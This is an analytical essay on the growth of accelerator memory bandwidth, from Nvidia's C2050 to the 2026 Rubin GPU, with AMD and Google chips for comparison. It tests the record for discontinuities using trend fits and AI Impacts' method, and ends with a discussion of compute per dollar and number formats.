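This gap came from the wait for a new processor, not from slow progress in memory. Suppliers were selling HBM2 at 2.4 Gb/s per pin by 2018, about the speed the A100 used in 2020. In late 2019, Nvidia filled part of the gap with the V100S, which paired the old chip with faster memory running at 2.2 Gb/s per pin and reached 1,134 GB/s. The V100S came only as a card for standard server slots, so Nvidia's own largest servers never used it.

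The A100 came out in May 2020, and a faster 80 GB version followed in November. Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.31 from the first A100 to the 80 GB version, and by a factor of 1.64 from there to the H100. A plot that leaves out the 80 GB version shows a single jump by a factor of 2.15.

The H100 brought HBM3 but kept the A100's five active stacks and number of wires, so its whole bandwidth gain came from raising the pin speed from 3.2 to 5.2 Gb/s, well below the 6.4 Gb/s in JEDEC's standard. At the full rate, the H100 would have had 4.1 TB/s. As with the P100, Nvidia launched below the standard and came close to it in a later product.

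The version of the H100 sold as a standard PCIe card, rather than as a module for Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, brought no generational step in bandwidth. It used HBM2e and had about 2.0 TB/s, the same as the 80 GB A100. Products with the same chip name can differ in bandwidth by a factor of 1.6, and the table gives the fastest version of each chip.

### Two chips in 2024 and a flat year in 2025

The H200, which shipped in the second quarter of 2024, had 43% more bandwidth than the H100. An extra memory stack and faster pins each contributed an increase of about 20%. Nvidia kept the same processor and fitted newer memory, as it had with the V100S (26% more bandwidth) and the 80 GB A100 (31%). These upgrades make the record smoother because Nvidia can use better memory as soon as it is available, without waiting for the next processor.

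The B200, from the Blackwell generation, followed only two quarters later with 8 TB/s. It joins two large processor dies in one package, with four memory stacks beside each die. Its bandwidth per die is 4 TB/s, less than the H200's 4.8 TB/s, so bandwidth rose from the H200 to the B200 only if one counts by package. There is good reason to count this way, because software treats the two dies as a single accelerator with one memory. But a B200 also contains about twice as much processor silicon as an H200 and costs more, so part of the increase comes from Nvidia selling more hardware as one product.

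In 2025 Nvidia released the B300, which raised memory capacity from 192 GB to 288 GB by using stacks with twelve layers instead of eight. It also raised 4-bit arithmetic throughput by about half, but bandwidth stayed at 8 TB/s. The B200's pins run at about 7.8 Gb/s, and memory makers already offered HBM3e at more than 9 Gb/s, so an upgrade of around 20% was possible in principle. The V100S, the 80 GB A100 and the H200 had all gained bandwidth without a new processor, but a forecast that the B300 would do the same would have been about 20% too high. Nvidia was already preparing its HBM4 chip for the following year.

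### How Rubin's bandwidth changed before launch

Rubin is the GPU in Nvidia's 2026 platform, and Vera is the accompanying processor. Nvidia published four bandwidth figures for Rubin in eighteen months. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) gives them as 13, 20.5, 22 and finally 19.2 TB/s. Each figure corresponds to a different pin speed, because the design kept eight stacks, each 2,048 wires wide.

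| Time | Bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | Pin speed required (Gb/s) | Factor over the B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Before January 2026 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 2.4 |

At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin for the second half of 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported 288 GB of HBM4 and up to 13 TB/s. Wccftech described this as a 60% improvement over the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own CPU. That gain would have matched the step from the 80 GB A100 to the H100. Across eight stacks, 13 TB/s implied a pin speed of only 6.3 Gb/s, below the 8 Gb/s that JEDEC set as the standard rate for HBM4 in April 2025. At the standard rate, the same stacks would deliver 16.4 TB/s.

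NVIDIA (2026) described the finished platform on 5 January 2026, during the CES trade show, by which time bandwidth had risen to 22 TB/s. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026), the company wanted to stay ahead of AMD's coming MI455X, for which AMD had announced 19.6 TB/s. Competition is a plausible motive, but the article is unreliable on details. It calls 22.2 TB/s a 10% increase over the GTC 2025 figure, but that figure was 13 TB/s, which makes the increase 71%. The article probably means a later revision, since a rise from 20.5 TB/s would be about 8%. It also attributes the race to the number of layers, eight for Nvidia and twelve for AMD. Those appear to be stack counts, since eight and twelve stacks of 36 GB give 288 GB and 432 GB, the capacities of the two chips.

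NVIDIA's datasheet of June 2026 still listed 22 TB/s, with a footnote that all values were preliminary "and subject to change". NVIDIA now lists 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s for each GPU, and 1,400 TB/s for the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. According to Amir, NVIDIA edited its product page between 1 and 11 September. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, citing ServeTheHome, describes the new specifications as final. They lower memory bandwidth by 13% and the speed of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, by 17%, from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s. Arithmetic speed stayed the same.

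The memory itself could apparently have run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) reports stacks with pin speeds above 11 Gb/s and more than 2.8 TB/s each, so eight would deliver over 22 TB/s. Nvidia may have made the cut so that it could use slower stacks and buy from more suppliers while memory was scarce. The processor or the heat of the whole package could also be the limit, and the specifications alone aren't enough to tell which.

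Rubin shipped in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports nearly $20 billion in revenue from the platform in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October. Nvidia therefore changed the figure in the same quarter that volume shipments began. Its US product page lists the rack as available now.

The shipped chip has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B300. Half of the early coverage describes a specification that did not ship. SemiAnalysis and the vendor page CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* both give a factor of 2.8 over Blackwell, which was correct for the January specification. Nvidia met the date it had announced in March 2025, and the memory type and capacity were also as announced. Only the bandwidth changed, and the shipped figure was 48% above the first announcement and 13% below the highest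 announced figure.

The step is smaller for Nvidia's HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU board for ordinary servers. Its specified bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, according to ServerNews, and its memory from 2.3 TB to 2 TB. Each GPU therefore has about 250 GB of memory and 16 TB/s of bandwidth, only twice the bandwidth of a B300. Both cuts are consistent with Nvidia disabling one of each GPU's eight stacks and rounding the results, much as it once sold a P100 with three stacks instead of four. Nvidia does not give the number of stacks for this version, so this is inferred from the totals.

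Memory bandwidth grew 2.4 times from the B200 to Rubin, but dense 4-bit arithmetic grew 3.5 times, from 10 quadrillion to 35 quadrillion operations per second, according to CUDO Compute. In the roofline model, a program must therefore perform about 1,820 4-bit operations per byte transferred to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy, up from 1,250 on the B200. SemiAnalysis reports that 16-bit arithmetic speed rose only about 1.6 times over the GB200, so the gap between memory and arithmetic narrowed for programs that use 16-bit numbers.

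The next chip on Nvidia's roadmap is Rubin Ultra. Wccftech's coverage of the 2025 announcement listed 2,304 memory stacks per rack. Once an obvious unit error is corrected, the listed total bandwidth works out to about 32 TB/s for each 16-stack GPU, which would be 1.7 times Rubin's shipped figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, relaying a report in The Information, says Nvidia has tested versions with fewer stacks and with HBM4 in place of HBM4E. With eight stacks of HBM4 at the current pin speed, Rubin Ultra would have no more bandwidth than Rubin. Nvidia has told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap is intact.

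### Capacity jumps at other times

Memory capacity grew 96-fold from the C2050 to Rubin, doubling about every 2.5 years, close to the 2.3 years for bandwidth. In Epoch AI's survey of AI accelerators up to 2023, both doubled about every four years. Capacity and bandwidth grow together over long periods, and many chips gain some of each, but a chip rarely makes a large gain in both.

Capacity doubled four times in the table, with the M2090, the K40, the V100S and the 80 GB A100, and bandwidth rose by 15% to 31% each time. The four largest gains in bandwidth came with the P100, Rubin, the B200 and the H100. Capacity rose by 33% with the P100 and 36% with the B200, and did not change with Rubin or the H100. Only the H200 had large gains in both, 76% in capacity and 43% in bandwidth.

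Memory capacity can increase without any change in bandwidth. In 2018, Nvidia doubled the V100's capacity from 16 GB to 32 GB and left its bandwidth at 900 GB/s. The M40 also got a second version with 24 GB and the same 288 GB/s. The P100 therefore launched with less memory than an existing Nvidia card, despite having more than twice the bandwidth. Nvidia continued to sell cards with larger, slower memory alongside it, such as the P40, which was released later in 2016 with 24 GB of GDDR5 at 347 GB/s.

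Denser dies and taller stacks add capacity and can be used with an existing processor, but large gains in bandwidth usually require a new one. The B300 has 50% more capacity than the B200 and the same bandwidth. Rubin has the same 288 GB as the B300 and 2.4 times the bandwidth.

Capacity and bandwidth can be compared by the time an accelerator needs to read its whole memory once. This time rose from 21 milliseconds on the C2050 to 42 on the K40, as capacity grew faster than bandwidth. It fell to 22 on the P100, rose to 39 on the 80 GB A100, fell to 24 on the H100 and rose to 36 on the B300. Rubin needs 15 milliseconds, the shortest time in the table. Over sixteen years the time has stayed between 15 and 42 milliseconds, although capacity and bandwidth have each grown about a hundredfold.

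Capacity has also begun to fall in some products. The HGX version of Rubin, at about 250 GB per GPU, has less memory than the B300 it follows. Nvidia announced 1 TB for Rubin Ultra, but Tom's Hardware reports tests with 192 GB and 256 GB because of an HBM shortage. A Rubin Ultra with 192 GB would have no more memory than the B200 of 2024.

### AMD and Google

AMD calls its data-centre accelerators Instinct. Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres and rents them to customers through its cloud service. The table gives the year each chip first reached customers or, for the TPU v4, entered service at Google.

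| Chip | Year | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Factor over maker's previous chip | Capacity (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Fury X (gaming card) | 2015 | 512 | | 4 |
| AMD MI25 | 2017 | 484 | 0.95 | 16 |
| AMD MI60 | 2018 | 1,024 | 2.12 | 32 |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 1,229 | 1.20 | 32 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 3,277 | 2.67 | 128 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 5,300 | 1.62 | 192 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 6,000 | 1.13 | 256 |
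| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8,000 | 1.33 | 288 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 (announced) | 23,300 | 2.91 | 432 |
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | 700 | | 16 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 900 | 1.29 | 32 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | 1,200 | 1.33 | 32 |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 2,765 | 2.30 | 95 |
| Google Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 1,640 | 0.59 | 32 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 7,370 | 4.49 | 192 |

AMD's steps are as uneven as Nvidia's, but they mostly came at other times. The MI60 passed the V100 in late 2018, a year before Nvidia's upgrade. The MI250X reached 3.3 TB/s in November 2021, nearly a year before the H100 shipped with about the same bandwidth. The MI300X, in December 2023, exceeded both the H100 and the H200, which shipped the following spring.

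AMD managed this mainly by using eight stacks on the MI250X and MI300X, when Nvidia used five or six. But the MI250X has two processor dies that appear to software as separate GPUs, each with half the memory. Counted per GPU, its bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, less than that of the 80 GB A100, so it does not fill the gap before the H100.

Combining both tables and counting the MI250X as one chip removes most of the large steps. The largest rise in the combined record before 2026 is a factor of 1.78, from the K40 to the Fury X. The P100's step falls from a factor of 2.54 to 1.43. The H100 had 64% more bandwidth than Nvidia's previous chip but raised the combined record by only 2%. A new record came at least every 18 months between 2010 and 2024.

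That pattern ended with HBM3e. The B200 set a record of 8 TB/s in late 2024, AMD's MI355X equalled it in 2025, and Google's Ironwood reached 7.4 TB/s later that year. All three use eight stacks of HBM3e, so no company could fill the gap between the others' generations. The record stayed at 8 TB/s for about 21 months, longer than any flat period since 2010, until Rubin raised it 2.4-fold. HBM4 is therefore the largest step in the combined record and the second largest in Nvidia's own, after the P100.

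AMD's HBM4 chip, the MI455X, is due in the same year as Nvidia's Rubin. Schilling (2026), in *Für Vera Rubin*, lists it with 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s. In January 2026, Nvidia specified 22 TB/s for Rubin, 12% more than AMD's 19.6 TB/s. AMD has since raised its figure and Nvidia has cut its own, so AMD's is now 21% higher. AMD's chip has twelve stacks, so it needs only about 7.6 Gb/s per pin, which is below JEDEC's standard rate, while Rubin needs 9.4 Gb/s. AMD's target looks easier for memory makers to meet, but the revisions to Rubin's specification are a reason to wait for the shipped product before recording 23.3 TB/s.

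No Google chip set a bandwidth record in any year of the two tables. Each one roughly matched or trailed the best Nvidia chip already on sale, and the TPU v5p of late 2023 had less bandwidth than the year-old H100. The size of Google's increases depends heavily on which chips one compares. Google advertised Ironwood as having 4.5 times the bandwidth of Trillium, but Trillium was a smaller chip with only 32 GB of memory and less bandwidth than the v5p. Ironwood has 2.7 times the bandwidth of the v5p, the last large TPU before it, which came out about two years earlier.

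## Testing the bandwidth record for discontinuities

Whether a step in bandwidth counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend before it, and published estimates of that trend range from a doubling every 2.7 years to one every four years. All of them assume exponential growth, which is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of bandwidth against release date. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the growth rate.

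### Published estimates of the trend

Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth doubled every four years across 47 accelerators, with a 90% interval of 3 to 5 years. It got the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to 1,000 random samples drawn from the dataset. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which chips are in the dataset, but it doesn't test whether a straight line is the right shape. For 1,948 general-purpose GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of them never used for machine learning, the doubling time was 3.64 years.

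Gholami and colleagues estimated that memory bandwidth rose 1.6-fold every two years, doubling about every three years, or about 100-fold over 20 years. They fitted a trend line to generations of memory technology, from GDDR3 to HBM2e, so each technology counts once, regardless of how many products used it.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of Nvidia chips, with 102 data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years across all of them, every 2.9 years among the 47 with HBM, and every 2.7 years among the 18 top chips, one for each year. Each year's top chip is the one with the highest average arithmetic speed among those with a published price. The fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in bandwidth among the top chips (R² = 0.98), but only 73% among all 102, because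 Nvidia sells small, cheap cards in the same year as its flagships.

The table compares these estimates with the same kind of line fitted to Nvidia's 15 flagships from the C2050 to Rubin.

| Data | Chips | Years | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning accelerators | 47 | 2010–2023 | 4 | 19% |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs | 1,948 | 2006–2021 | 3.6 | 21% |
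| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all data-centre GPUs | 102 | 2007–2025 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Gholami and colleagues, memory generations | | 20 years | 2.9 | 26% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top chip per year | 18 | 2007–2025 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Nvidia flagships up to the H100 | 11 | 2010–2022 | 2.8 | 29% |
| Nvidia flagships up to the B300 | 14 | 2010–2025 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Nvidia flagships up to Rubin | 15 | 2010–2026 | 2.5 | 33% |

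The estimated growth rate depends more on which chips are included than on which years. Flagship bandwidth was already doubling every 2.8 years up to 2022, so most of the gap with Epoch AI's estimate of four years comes from the slower chips in its dataset. Adding the four flagships since the H100 raises the growth rate from 29% to 33% a year. Leaving out the M40 and the B300, which added no bandwidth, barely changes the rate.

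A line fitted to only the last five chips, from the H100 to Rubin, gives growth of 57% a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years. Five chips in less than four years are a weak basis for a trend, and Rubin alone makes the line steeper.

*Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether data centres could run self-driving cars' software over mobile networks, projects memory bandwidth as a smooth trend. It derives annual growth of 31% from Nvidia's chips between the A100 and the B300, and assumes that growth will slow from 2025. Even without any slowing, 31% growth would raise the B300's 8 TB/s to only about 10.5 TB/s in 2026, but Rubin shipped that year with 19.2 TB/s. The projection may still turn out to be reasonable over a decade, but its figure for the first year was too low by almost half.

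### AI Impacts' method applied to Nvidia's flagships

AI Impacts takes the best figure known at each date and requires at least two earlier data points before it will assess a new one. The researcher decides whether the earlier trend looks linear or exponential and how far back it goes. The earlier growth rate is then the average between the first and last points of that stretch. AI Impacts doesn't fit a line through all of them. For exponential growth, the calculation is:

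years ahead of trend = doublings in the new step × earlier doubling time − years since the previous point

Bandwidth doubled from 144 GB/s on the C2050 to 288 GB/s on the M40 in 5.5 years. The P100 reached 732 GB/s, 2.54 times the M40's bandwidth. That is 1.35 doublings, which would have taken 7.4 years at the earlier rate. The P100 came only half a year after the M40, so it was 6.9 years ahead of trend. This falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

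The table shows the same calculation for every flagship that raised bandwidth and has two predecessors. Each trend starts with the C2050, and the M40 and B300 count as data points.

| Chip | Earlier doubling time (years) | Years of progress in the step | Years since previous chip | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K20X | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| K40 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
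| P100 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| V100 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| V100S | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.25 | −1.3 |
| A100 40GB | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A100 80GB | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| H200 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| B200 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Rubin multiplied bandwidth by almost as much as the P100 did, but it is only 2.3 years ahead of trend, because bandwidth had been growing twice as fast before Rubin as before the P100. The H100's 64% gain over the 80 GB A100 was large but exactly on trend, because two years of growth at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain.

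Uncertainty about dates has little effect on the results. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive delivered the first H200 by hand in March 2024, while mass production began late in the second quarter. Dating the chip from that delivery would move it from 0.1 years behind trend to 0.2 years ahead.

### How the P100's result changes with the choices

Other reasonable choices move the P100 from almost no lead to well past the ten-year line.

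| Choice | Years the P100 is ahead of trend |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential trend from the C2050 to the M40 | 6.9 |
| The same, starting in 2007 | 5.5 |
| The same, without the M40 | 2.2 |
| Counting the two-processor K80 as one chip | 0.1 |
| Including AMD's Fury X | 0.4 |
| Linear trend from the C2050 to the M40 | 16.5 |
| Linear trend, without the M40 | 8.3 |
| Exponential trend from the K40 to the M40 | infinite |

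The M40 had the same bandwidth as the K40, yet including it triples the P100's lead over the earlier trend. AI Impacts' rule that a catch-up after a stall scores zero works only if the stall contains no data points. Without the M40, the method compares the P100 with the K40 and subtracts all 2.5 years between them. With it, the method subtracts only half a year, and the two flat years also lower the earlier growth rate. The lower figure, which excludes the M40, seems to me a fairer measure of surprise in bandwidth itself because the M40 did not set a new record. However, someone who bought accelerators in 2015 would probably have seen the stall as part of the trend.

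Only the linear trend gives a finite result above ten years. AI Impacts tends to treat a curve as linear if it doesn't bend upwards, and Nvidia's GDDR5 record barely does. Bandwidth rose by about 34, 48 and 38 GB/s a year from one chip to the next, and then not at all. At the average of 26 GB/s a year, the P100's extra 444 GB/s would have taken 17 years. But AI Impacts also leans towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases, and a longer record supports that here. Del Sozzo and colleagues start in 2007 with Nvidia's C870, at 76.8 GB/s, and the yearly gains grew from then until 2013. The linear trend also predicted later bandwidth poorly, since it gives only about 570 GB/s for 2026.

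The method fails if the trend starts at the K40. Bandwidth did not grow between the K40 and the M40, so any later improvement would represent infinitely many years of progress. Two points with the same value meet AI Impacts' minimum, but it would not be sensible to call them an established trend.

Counting more products has the opposite effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a card with two processors as one GPU, which gives the K80 of 2014 a bandwidth of 480 GB/s, so the P100 adds little to the record. Including the Fury X, which had 512 GB/s in 2015, has much the same effect. The Fury X was 1.4 years ahead of the Nvidia trend, or 0.6 years if the record also includes AMD's previous gaming card, the R9 290X. In a record that combines Nvidia's and AMD's chips, Rubin is also about 1.4 years ahead, and no chip is further ahead.

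The P100 would also have come much closer to the line, under the same method, if its memory had run at the full HBM2 rate of 1,024 GB/s. The first calculation in the table would then have put it 9.6 years ahead.

Chips that keep their models in SRAM would produce a clear discontinuity. Cerebras announced the CS-3 in early 2024 with 21,000 TB/s, over 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth. That is 12.6 doublings, or about 33 years ahead of trend. Groq's chip has roughly 80 TB/s, according to Patel and Singh, which is 24 times the H100's bandwidth and 12.6 years ahead of trend. But every GPU also has some SRAM on the processor that is much faster than its main memory. Counting Cerebras's SRAM but not Nvidia's caches compares different kinds of memory, and that mismatch accounts for most of the 33 years.

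### How large a step would have to be

A chip needs a much larger gain over the previous chip to be ten years ahead of trend when bandwidth has been growing quickly. The table gives the required gain for each growth rate above.

| Earlier trend | Doubling time (years) | Gain needed after one year | Gain needed after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia flagships, C2050 to M40 | 5.5 | 4.0× | 4.5× |
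| Epoch AI, 47 accelerators | 4 | 6.7× | 8× |
| Gholami and colleagues | 2.9 | 13× | 17× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top chips | 2.7 | 17× | 22× |
| Nvidia flagships, C2050 to Rubin | 2.5 | 22× | 30× |
| Nvidia flagships, H100 to Rubin | 1.5 | 140× | 220× |

A chip released a year after Rubin would need about 430 TB/s of memory bandwidth to be ten years ahead of the flagship trend. If Nvidia doubled the width of each memory stack, doubled the pin speed and went from 8 stacks to 24 in one product, bandwidth would rise 12-fold to 230 TB/s, still short of that threshold.

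The test is almost impossible for chips with HBM to pass, so their failure is weak evidence that bandwidth grows smoothly. Ten years of progress means a 22% jump for a quantity that grows 2% a year, but a 17-fold jump for one that grows 33% a year. A customer may care that a new chip produces text 2.4 times as fast, whether or not the chip was ten years ahead of trend.

### Distance from the trend line

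Another test is to measure how far each chip lies from the line fitted to all 15 flagships. The line's R² is 0.97, but that doesn't establish that growth was smooth. The invented stepped series in the opening section, in which bandwidth grows alternately by factors of 1.25 and 3.2, also has an R² of 0.97. When bandwidth rises a hundredfold, the overall trend accounts for nearly all the variation, so steps of two or three times hardly lower R².

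The residuals, or distances from the line, are more useful. A typical flagship lies about 33% above or 25% below the line, a year of growth either way. Two chips are much further out. The M40 had 45% less bandwidth than the line implies, putting it 2.1 years behind, and Rubin has 76% more, putting it 2.0 years ahead.

The P100 lies only 22% above the line. In half a year, Nvidia went from about two years behind its long-run trend to a little under a year ahead, so the move to HBM2 mostly made up for the stall before it. Bandwidth then grew more slowly than average, and by the end of 2019 the V100S was 30% below the line. The invented stepped series also falls behind and catches up in this way.

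The residuals also follow a curve. The first three chips are above the fitted line, those from the V100S to the H200 are all below it, and two of the last three are above it. Steps around a steady trend can produce this pattern by chance, but accelerating growth can also produce it.

### How much of the growth came in a few steps

Bandwidth doubled 7.1 times between the C2050 and Rubin. The P100 and Rubin together contributed 2.6 of those doublings. Adding the B200 and H100 brings the total to 4.1, so four of the twelve steps account for 58% of the growth.

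Steady growth would also produce unequal steps, because the gaps between releases vary from six months to two and a half years. If bandwidth had grown at a constant rate and Nvidia had released its record-setting chips on the same dates, 52% of the growth would have come in the four longest gaps. The table shows the same comparison for the combined record of Nvidia and AMD.

| Record | Steps | Share in two largest steps | Same share under steady growth | Share in four largest steps | Same share under steady growth |
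| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia flagships | 12 | 37% | 29% | 58% | 52% |
| Nvidia and AMD | 15 | 30% | 20% | 49% | 37% |

Bandwidth growth was only moderately more concentrated than it would have been at a steady rate, and much of the unevenness in Nvidia's record comes from its release dates. The combined record is less concentrated because AMD's chips filled several of Nvidia's gaps. It still differs more from steady growth than Nvidia's record does, mainly because Rubin alone contributed 18% of the combined growth.

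### Steps around a trend or a faster trend

Chips up to 2025 give little sign that growth has sped up. A line fitted to the 14 flagships through the B300 predicts about 9.4 TB/s for the third quarter of 2026, with a 95% range of 5.2 to 16.8 TB/s. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is above that range. The 13 TB/s Nvidia first announced is well within it, and the 16.4 TB/s that eight HBM4 stacks deliver at JEDEC's standard rate is also within it. Rubin exceeds the range because Nvidia asked memory makers for faster pins than the standard required.

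A common way to test for a change in growth rate is to fit one line to the chips before a certain date and another to those after it, then check whether two lines fit better than one by more than chance would explain. With the split after the H100, an improvement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the growth rate had never changed. Excluding Rubin raises that figure to 38%, so the evidence for faster growth depends on one chip. Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence, because the H100 is an obvious place to split the record only in hindsight. The calculation also treats the chips as independent, although one company chose all of their specifications and release dates.

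Two-die packages and yearly releases could sustain faster growth for some time. But the number of dies in a package cannot keep doubling indefinitely, and HBM has doubled its interface width once in 13 years. Ma and Patterson also report that the price per GB/s of an HBM stack rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make.

The next few chips will distinguish the two explanations better than any test on the existing ones. If growth returns to its 2010 to 2025 rate, the trend line will not reach Rubin's 19.2 TB/s until early 2029, so a flat period or a few small gains would bring the record back to the trend. If growth continues at the 57% a year seen since the H100, the best chip in early 2029 will have about 60 TB/s. Rubin Ultra could give an early indication. The roughly 32 TB/s implied by Nvidia's 2025 announcement would match the faster rate, while a cheaper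 version with no more bandwidth than Rubin would not rule out either explanation.

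## Compute per dollar under the same tests

In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, compute per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic on 33 machine-learning chips, close to the 2.3-year doubling time for arithmetic speed. The 90% interval for compute per dollar, 1.6 to 2.9 years, corresponds to growth of 27% to 54% a year. Like the interval for bandwidth, it doesn't show whether growth was smooth, though forecasters often treat compute per dollar as a smooth trend.

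### Estimates of the growth rate

Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so each estimate depends on assumptions about what buyers paid. The 2023 survey spread each chip's price over two years of use. For chips that customers could only rent, it took Google's cloud price and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin. For a later comparison of leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the server and its networking. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses purchase prices in 2024 dollars and excludes electricity and cooling. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of their 102 GPUs because they found no price.

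*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check from whole systems. From 2019 to 2025, the supercomputers' performance doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, which implies about 26% more performance per dollar each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in compute per dollar per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023 survey | 33 machine-learning chips, 32-bit | 39% |
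| Epoch AI, hardware database | Leading AI chips | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Chips bought from 2023 to 2025, all formats | 49% |
| Pilz and colleagues | AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | about 26% |

### Compute per dollar of the chips sold since 2023

The 49% figure comes from a different kind of calculation. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount buyers spent on them:

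performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, in whichever format gives the highest result. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The calculation covers 24 chips and adjusts prices to 2025 dollars. An exponential fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

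That average covers two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and H200, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. If an H100 at its 2025 price is set to 1, the totals from Epoch AI's quarterly figures are 0.92 in the first quarter of 2023, 1.03 in the third quarter of 2024, 2.27 a year later and 2.32 at the end of 2025. Measured in doublings, 84% of the growth over the three years came in four of the eleven quarterly changes, compared with 36% if growth had been steady.

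Some of this shape comes from the method. Epoch AI uses one fixed price per chip throughout, except for the H100 and H200, whose shared price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The series therefore changes mainly when buyers switch products, and it misses discounts on other chips. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, so Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 against 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI (2026) still listed the 49% figure in November 2026, but the series stops at the end of 2025, before Rubin.

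### Number formats and tensor cores

Arithmetic speed also rises in steps, and their size and timing depend on which operations one counts. According to Epoch AI's guide to its hardware database, an A100 performs 19 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its general-purpose units and 160 trillion on its tensor cores. The tensor cores can also perform 310 trillion 16-bit or 620 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the highest speed is more than thirty times the lowest.

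A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies small tables of numbers in a single operation. Nvidia introduced it with the V100 in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the first version multiplied two 4 × 4 tables of 16-bit numbers and added a third in every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary core does one of each per cycle.

Reuther's *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* lists a peak of 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the P100 and 125 trillion for the V100, a 5.9-fold increase. Memory bandwidth rose only 1.23-fold between the two chips. Without its tensor cores, the V100 would have reached about 31 trillion, 1.5 times the P100's peak.

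The table shows how the growth from the P100 to the H100 is distributed under four ways of counting arithmetic. The general-purpose rows leave out tensor cores, and the other rows use whichever units are fastest.

| What is counted | P100 to V100 | V100 to A100 | A100 to H100 | P100 to H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 1.5× | 1.2× | 3.4× | 6.3× |
| 32-bit, fastest units | 1.5× | 9.9× | 3.2× | 47× |
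| 16-bit, fastest units | 5.9× | 2.5× | 3.2× | 47× |
| Fastest format of 8 bits or more | 5.9× | 5.0× | 3.2× | 93× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2.2× | 4.6× |

The V100's tensor cores handled only 16-bit numbers, and the A100 was the first Nvidia chip whose tensor cores also handled 32-bit numbers. Total growth is therefore the same in the two middle rows, but the jump comes in 2017 in one and in 2020 in the other. Multiplying speed by bit width, as Epoch AI does for chip sales, gives the same factors as the 16-bit row. This removes the gain from using shorter numbers but keeps the gain from tensor cores.

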